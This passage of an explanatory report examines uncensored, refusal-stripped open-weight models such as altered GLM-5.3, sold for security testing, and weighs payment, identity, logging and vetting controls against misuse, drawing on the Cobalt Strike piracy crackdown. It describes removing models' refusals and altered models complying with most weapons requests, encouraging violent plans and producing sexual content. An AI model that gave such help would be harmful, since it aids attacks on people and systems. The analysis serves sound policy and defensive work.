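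Wright reported that Anthropic expects governments and other groups to use models like GLM-5.3 to cause real harm. Vonk notes that Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits commercially if people conclude that closed models are safer. CAISI and Irregular also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable for an open-weight model, so the evidence of its ability doesn't depend on Anthropic. Anthropic's prediction of harm is harder to check because much of the misuse would leave little trace.

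### Why private use rarely appears in incident data

Anthropic could describe criminals' use of Claude because it runs the model and monitors the accounts. Nobody can monitor a model on a criminal's own computer in the same way. Axios points out that OpenAI will probably detect and ban an attacker who uses ChatGPT, while someone who runs GLM-5.2 privately has no provider that could detect or ban them.

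Abliteration runs its own model but doesn't keep conversations, so it can't search old ones for signs of an attack. Its usage data would help police only if they already had a suspect and a reason to ask Abliteration.

A victim's records don't usually show whether an attacker used a language model, or which one. They may contain the attacker's commands and malware, but the same command could have come from a person, Claude or an altered GLM-5.3. The style of a program sometimes suggests that an AI wrote it, but not which model. Investigators are more likely to identify the model from a seized computer, an attacker's boasts on a forum, or malware that contacts a model while it runs.

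Differences in detection can badly distort the public record. Suppose 100 criminals use monitored models and the providers catch 30 of them. Another 300 use private or unlogged models, and investigators identify the model in 1% of those cases. The record would contain 30 cases involving monitored models and three involving private or unlogged ones, although three times as many criminals used the latter.

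A drop in the number of attackers Anthropic reports could also be misleading. Some attackers may have stopped, but others may have moved to a service that keeps no records. The lack of a confirmed attack through Abliteration would therefore be weak evidence that its service adds little.

Abliteration could produce better evidence without storing customers' conversations. It could run software that classifies each request as it arrives and keeps only monthly totals, such as the number of requests for phishing messages or exploits. These totals would show what share of requests could help an attacker and whether that share jumped after an announcement like the one about the PHP flaws, though not whether the requests came from red teams or thieves.

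### Weapons and other misuse outside computing

Abliteration's editing also removes refusals on subjects that security teams don't need help with, which is why its AI could answer TechCrunch's request about a dangerous pathogen.

In a 2026 pilot study, counterterrorism researchers tested how willing models are to help with such requests. They asked each question once, without a jailbreak or a follow-up, and graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models. Two of the models had been altered, and these complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of the answers were full refusals, and another 15% began with a warning or refusal but then gave the help.

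The researchers also tried to measure how much the models add to what a web search provides. For each request, they ran equivalent searches, collected what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and compared it with the model's answer. Around a third of the answers gave real help beyond the search results. Fifteen of the 27 models produced at least one such answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive material.

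Most of those 15 must have been ordinary models, since only two were altered. But "at least one" is an easy threshold to meet when each model gave about 90 answers on average. Even an answer that goes beyond a web search may not enable an attack, because the person would still need materials, practical skill and time to work unnoticed.

Removing refusals probably helps attackers most on the subjects that ordinary models refuse most often. The models refused about 80% of the requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection or planning with AI agents. Someone who wants help with explosives therefore has more reason to look for an unrestricted service than someone who wants to avoid detection.

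By July 2026 the counterterrorism researchers had recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which a person used AI for practical help. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. The AI did not necessarily cause the deaths, since some of the attackers might have succeeded without it. Cases also tend to become public only months or years later, after an arrest or trial, so the count is weak evidence about models released in 2026.

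Samuel Hunter told NPR that some altered models encourage a person who describes a violent plan. A web search doesn't do that, so comparing only the information that a model and a search provide would miss part of what the service adds.

People probably use uncensored models more often for sexual content than for weapons. Lin and colleagues found that 52 of the 188 AI web applications they examined ran on uncensored models. Many of the 52 offered sexual role-play or stories, and some of the material involved children. Forum members used such models mainly for sexual role-play, malicious code and hacking. Abliteration says it excludes text describing child sexual abuse, which would remove one of the worst of these uses if the exclusion works.

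Penetration testers don't need a model to discuss pathogens or bombs, so a service built only for security teams could block those subjects with little effect on its customers. Abliteration also sells to content moderators, who may need examples of terrorist material to train their own filters. It could verify those customers' identities and give them a separate version, while blocking the subjects for everyone who signs up to test a website.

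## Whether payment, login and identity checks keep misusers out

If Abliteration could keep thieves from opening accounts, it wouldn't need to refuse exploit requests. Providers' attempts to keep misusers out range from charging money to reading customers' conversations. Most of these controls are more useful for finding a culprit after an attack than for recognising one at sign-up.

### Payment and login

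A price mainly keeps out people who are merely curious or short of money, and it makes opening hundreds of accounts expensive. But $20 a month won't stop a gang that expects to collect a ransom. Pingu's $200 price would deter more bored teenagers, but also more honest students. After misuse, police can trace a payment to the customer's card or bank account, unless the customer used a stolen card or a payment method that hides their identity.

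Users can sometimes try a model before paying. Abliteration's free preview is too small for much misuse, but it lets anyone check whether the model will answer their requests.

A login identifies an account, but not the person using it or their purpose. Requiring one deters almost nobody, but the provider needs it to ban a customer, limit their use or notice that fifty suspicious requests came from the same account. After an attack, login records can show when an account was active, but they can also point to the wrong person, because a thief may have used an honest firm's access key, as the group Storm-2139 did with keys belonging to Microsoft's customers. And when a whole department shares a key, the provider can't tell which employee wrote a request.

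### Asking what the access is for

Anyone can claim to be a security researcher on a sign-up form. Asking customers about their work may deter a few people who are reluctant to lie in writing, and a false answer can later help show that a customer meant to deceive the provider. Asking is much more useful when someone checks whether the answer makes sense.

Strategic Cyber LLC once refused a request for a trial copy of Cobalt Strike, a program that red teams use to simulate attacks. The request apparently came from a detective in a small town's police department. The department was real, and the company had no concerns about its identity or location, but the company couldn't see why a small police force would need the program.

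A few days later the company received an oddly written reply from the same address, under the name "Minolta Copier". The first part of the address turned out to be the model number of an internet-connected printer. The company concluded that somebody had broken into the department's systems, and telephoned the department to warn it. If the company had checked only the organisation, it would have accepted this applicant.

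### Identity and organisation checks

An identity check deters people mainly because an attack traced to their account could lead police to them. That matters less to someone in a country that doesn't prosecute attacks on foreigners. A criminal may also use another person's identity, or take over an account whose owner has already passed the check.

Abliteration's doubts about identity checks are partly justified, because a passport can't show whether a hospital has agreed to a security test. But people who have given their real names risk more by misusing the service, so the checks can deter misuse even without revealing anyone's intentions. According to famesystems, the company also warns that access barriers could exclude smaller providers.

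Some honest customers will leave rather than show identification. When Anthropic began requiring identity checks for certain uses of Claude, Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* warned that users might move elsewhere.

Checking that a customer is an organisation, which may mean checking its company registration or professional accreditation, keeps out people who act alone, including both thieves and independent researchers. It also gives police and victims a company to pursue after misuse. The check can fail if a criminal registers his own company, or if an employee of a real company abuses its access. OpenAI therefore checks the government ID of the person who submits an organisation's application, and requires them to declare that they have authority to sign.

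### Contracts

A contract lets the provider close an account without first proving a crime, and it restrains customers with money or a reputation to lose. It does little against someone who signed with a false name, because the provider can't find them to sue.

Keeping misusers out also depends on the provider's willingness to enforce its rules. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that websites and social media platforms have long had acceptable use rules, but that enforcement is uneven.

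Abliteration's terms require written permission for every target. The hospital's engineer could probably get this from a manager in an afternoon. A provider would learn more about the test by reading that permission and calling the hospital to confirm it than by checking the engineer's passport. It is unclear whether Abliteration ever asks to see the permission.

### Full logging and zero retention

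A log helps only if someone reads it or can obtain it later. Suppose police learn in June that an intruder broke into a hospital in March, probably with an exploit written by a language model. If the intruder used Pingu Unchained under the terms Audn.ai announced in 2025, the company could search its logs for the hospital's name or the exploit's code and tell police which account had requested the exploit. The log's signature would help show that nobody had altered the record.

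If the intruder used Abliteration, there would be usage data to search but no conversations, and the usage data may since have been deleted. Under its *Zero Retention* policy, last updated in January 2026, Abliteration typically keeps usage data while the account exists and for any further period the law requires. Customers can ask it to delete their account and billing records, although it may keep what it legally must. Its Policy Gateway stores each decision without the text of the request or answer, so an auditor might learn that the Gateway had allowed a request for an exploit but not what the exploit was for.

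Privacy is still a good reason for zero retention, because anyone who stole a year of penetration testers' conversations would have ways into many companies. A provider that never stores the conversations can't leak them, hand them over in a lawsuit or let a curious employee read them.

In late 2026 Fortra, the security company that now owns Cobalt Strike, suffered what it called an "AI-driven cybersecurity event". According to *Cobalt Strike 4.13.1 and License Reissuance* (Harrison, 2026), the company believed the incident hadn't affected information about Cobalt Strike customers. If a similar attack hit a host that kept full logs, every client described in them might need to know about it.

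A provider could compromise by deleting conversations after a fixed time. But a 30-day log won't help a hospital that discovers a break-in 60 days after it happened, and each extra month of storage puts more clients' secrets at risk. Customers also can't check whether a provider deletes anything, so either policy needs an independent audit.

### Reading the logs

Reviewing conversations can stop a customer who keeps misusing the service, because each new request adds evidence. It is less likely to stop someone who needs a single exploit and gets it before anyone looks. It also takes a lot of work, since most of the conversations that software flags may be innocent.

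Suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations a month, 100 of which involve misuse. Software catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A reviewer would receive 90 harmful conversations and 999 harmless ones, and reading them at five minutes each would take about 91 hours. Audn.ai's single founder could spend more than two working weeks a month on this and still have to guess whether some customers had permission.

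### Rules that customers write

Rules set by the customer restrain the customer's employees and anyone who steals an employee's access key. They can also help the customer find out who caused a problem. A sample policy in Abliteration's *LLMs for Security Teams* sends requests outside the agreed scope of a test to a person for review. It also limits each user to two million tokens a day, which would slow down someone using a stolen key even if the software couldn't recognise the misuse. The company suggests a separate project and key for each client, so that a security firm can cut off one without interrupting work for the others.

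A criminal with his own account sets the rules for it, so only limits that Abliteration applies to everyone would affect him. SC Media reported in September 2026 that the company was working on preventing violence. The company could also try to prevent some computer crimes.

### An invented screening example

The numbers in this example are invented. A service receives 1,000 applications, 20 of them from people who intend misuse. Its check stops 80% of the misusers but also rejects 10% of the honest applicants.

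| Applicants | Barred | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 who intend misuse | 16 | 4 |
| 980 honest | 98 | 882 |

Most of the people the check bars are honest, but it may still be worthwhile, because one misuser can do far more harm than one wrong rejection. Leaving aside the cost of running it, the check pays if an admitted misuser does more than about six times as much harm as a wrong rejection:

98 ÷ 16 ≈ 6.1

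If half of the barred misusers then find an equally good service elsewhere, the check prevents misuse by only eight people, and the threshold doubles to about 12. This assumes that the honest applicants don't find a substitute. If half of them also switch without loss, the check harms only 49 of them and the threshold falls back to about six. Alternatives therefore weaken the case for a check mainly when criminals can use them more easily than honest firms can, for example because the alternatives are illegal.

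Admitting a misuser may be less than 12 times as harmful as rejecting an honest tester, even though a ransomware attack on a hospital would be far worse than that. Most misusers won't carry out a successful attack, and some who do would have managed without the service. Suppose an admitted misuser has a 1% chance of causing $400,000 of damage that he couldn't have caused otherwise, which is an expected harm of $4,000. If a wrong rejection costs an honest tester $500 in lost work, admitting the misuser is eight times as harmful, so the check is worthwhile at the lower threshold but not at the higher one.

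The result also depends on how many applicants are dishonest. With two misusers in 1,000 instead of 20, the same check would do more good than harm only if a misuser did more than about 62 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. A provider can lower this threshold by correcting its mistakes. In the original example, an appeal that quickly readmitted half of the rejected honest applicants would cut it from six to about three.

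### What happened with Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike shows what can happen when misusers can easily get around a check. It was developed in 2012 and imitates an intruder who has already broken into a network. Its maker wants it to "differ little from the advanced threat malware it emulates", so it is as clearly dual use as a model that writes exploits.

Fortra screens every order and trial request, considers whether the buyer has a plausible use for the program, and checks foreign buyers against US sanctions lists. It makes the trial version worse at evading defences. The full version adds a customer identifier to the files it generates, which can help investigators trace a misused copy to its buyer.

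Criminals got Cobalt Strike, a commercial security testing program, despite its seller's checks on buyers. They stole older versions, disabled the licence protection and shared the copies. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) linked ransomware associated with these pirated copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Some of the attacks delayed chemotherapy and forced hospitals to cancel procedures. Britain's National Crime Agency says the copies required little money or skill, partly because the legal version comes with free training guides and videos.

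Vetting had kept some misusers from buying Cobalt Strike, including whoever was behind the printer. But a single stolen copy could supply any number of people who would have failed the check. In the invented example, if all 16 barred misusers had downloaded a pirated copy the next day, the check would have prevented almost no harm while still leaving 98 honest applicants without the software.

### The campaign against the pirated copies

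On March 31, 2023, a US court let Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share information about attacks, disrupt the servers that criminals were using with pirated copies. The three could then ask internet providers to take the servers offline. Their case rested partly on copyright, since the criminals had altered and abused the companies' code.

Police joined in on a larger scale in June 2024, when the National Crime Agency coordinated a week of action against 690 instances of the program at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 (86%) were offline. The agency and its partners had prepared for more than two and a half years.

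In March 2025 Fortra reported that criminals were using 80% fewer unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike than two years earlier. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* reports that Fortra and its partners had seized more than 200 web domains. On average, they took down newly detected servers in less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. A Fortra executive told Cybersecurity Dive that the domains were "generally under U.S. jurisdiction". The American court therefore had less power over criminals who used domains elsewhere.

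The 80% figure comes from Cobalt Strike's vendor, and the remaining copies still mattered. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* found that Cobalt Strike remained the dominant offensive security tool on the malicious servers the company tracked that year.

Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2026) reports that detections of Cobalt Strike fell 68% in the first half of 2026, from 3,451 to 1,110. Over the same period, detections of Sliver, a free penetration-testing program that anyone can download, rose from 1,904 to 3,008. Spamhaus couldn't tell whether enforcement or a change in criminals' preferences explained the fall in Cobalt Strike detections.

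Sliver's gain equals 47% of Cobalt Strike's loss, close to the half who find another service in the invented example. But Spamhaus counted detections, not people, and some attackers may have moved to other tools. The total number of servers it saw controlling infected computers also fell by 30%, so some of Cobalt Strike's decline may have been unrelated to the campaign. Even so, enforcement probably made the pirated copies much less useful, though it took companies and police years of work.

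### Why a hosted model is easier to control

A company that hosts a service can switch off a customer's access, which the seller of an installed program often can't do. After the 2026 incident, Fortra revoked every current Cobalt Strike licence key and released a version that rejected the old ones. But Harrison told customers who were in the middle of a test that their existing installations would keep working until their licences expired. Fortra hadn't explained why it revoked every licence, according to Martin (2026), in *Fortra revokes all Cobalt Strike licenses after ‘AI-driven’ security incident*.

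Abliteration could cut off a customer at once by closing their account. A host can do this even to a misuser who got past its checks, whereas thieves can keep copying a stolen program. Checks should therefore work better for hosted models than they did for Cobalt Strike, as long as nobody steals the model itself.

Payment, login and identity checks are much more useful for keeping misusers away from a closed model such as GPT-6 Cyber than from Abliteration's products, because an applicant whom Abliteration rejects can use GLM-5.3 elsewhere without stealing it.

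Police would also find private models harder to track down than pirated copies of Cobalt Strike. A Cobalt Strike server has to communicate with the computers it controls, so researchers can look for it on the internet, but an attacker's language model can write an exploit without connecting to the victim's computer.

### Once the model is public

A provider that publishes a model's parameters gives up all these controls over people who run it on their own computers. Audn.ai appears to have done this with the altered GLM-5.3 models uploaded by the Audnai account, one of which Hugging Face removed. A login and signed logs like Pingu's don't apply to a downloaded model, and the publisher can't see whether users keep to the conditions they accepted.

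Withdrawing a published tool may do little to keep misusers out. The security company ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version of CyberStrikeAI, a penetration-testing tool, after attackers abused it. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that other people's copies remained available.

ARTEX, an AI hacking framework, kept spreading after it was removed from GitHub. Researchers later found 8,427 of its control panels exposed on the internet, and 7,596 of them, or 90%, had first appeared after the removal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). There may be fewer criminals than panels, since one person can run several and some people may be testing their own systems.

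### Questions to ask a provider

Almost any provider can say that it forbids misuse. Buyers, regulators and the companies that rent computers to providers can learn more from these questions:

- How many applicants did the provider reject last year, and how many accounts did it close for misuse? If both answers are zero, its rules may exist only on paper.
- Has anyone independent tested the check? A regulator could have some testers apply with false purposes and others apply honestly, then measure how often the provider makes each kind of mistake.
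- Does the provider ever ask for proof that a system's owner has agreed to a test, and does it contact the owner to confirm?
- If police arrived with a court order 90 days after an attack, what could the provider give them? The answer should name particular records, such as conversations or payment details.
- Who reads warnings of misuse, and how quickly can that person suspend an account on a Saturday night?
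- If a victim complains to the company that rents out the computers, can the provider find the customer responsible? If it can't, the rental company may have to choose between cutting off the whole service and doing nothing.
- Which limits still apply to a customer who writes their own rules?
- What could a thief steal from the provider about a buyer's clients, and has an outside auditor confirmed when the provider deletes it?
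- How long does it take a wrongly rejected or suspended customer to get a decision from a person?
- Can people download the same model, or one just as good, without passing the check?
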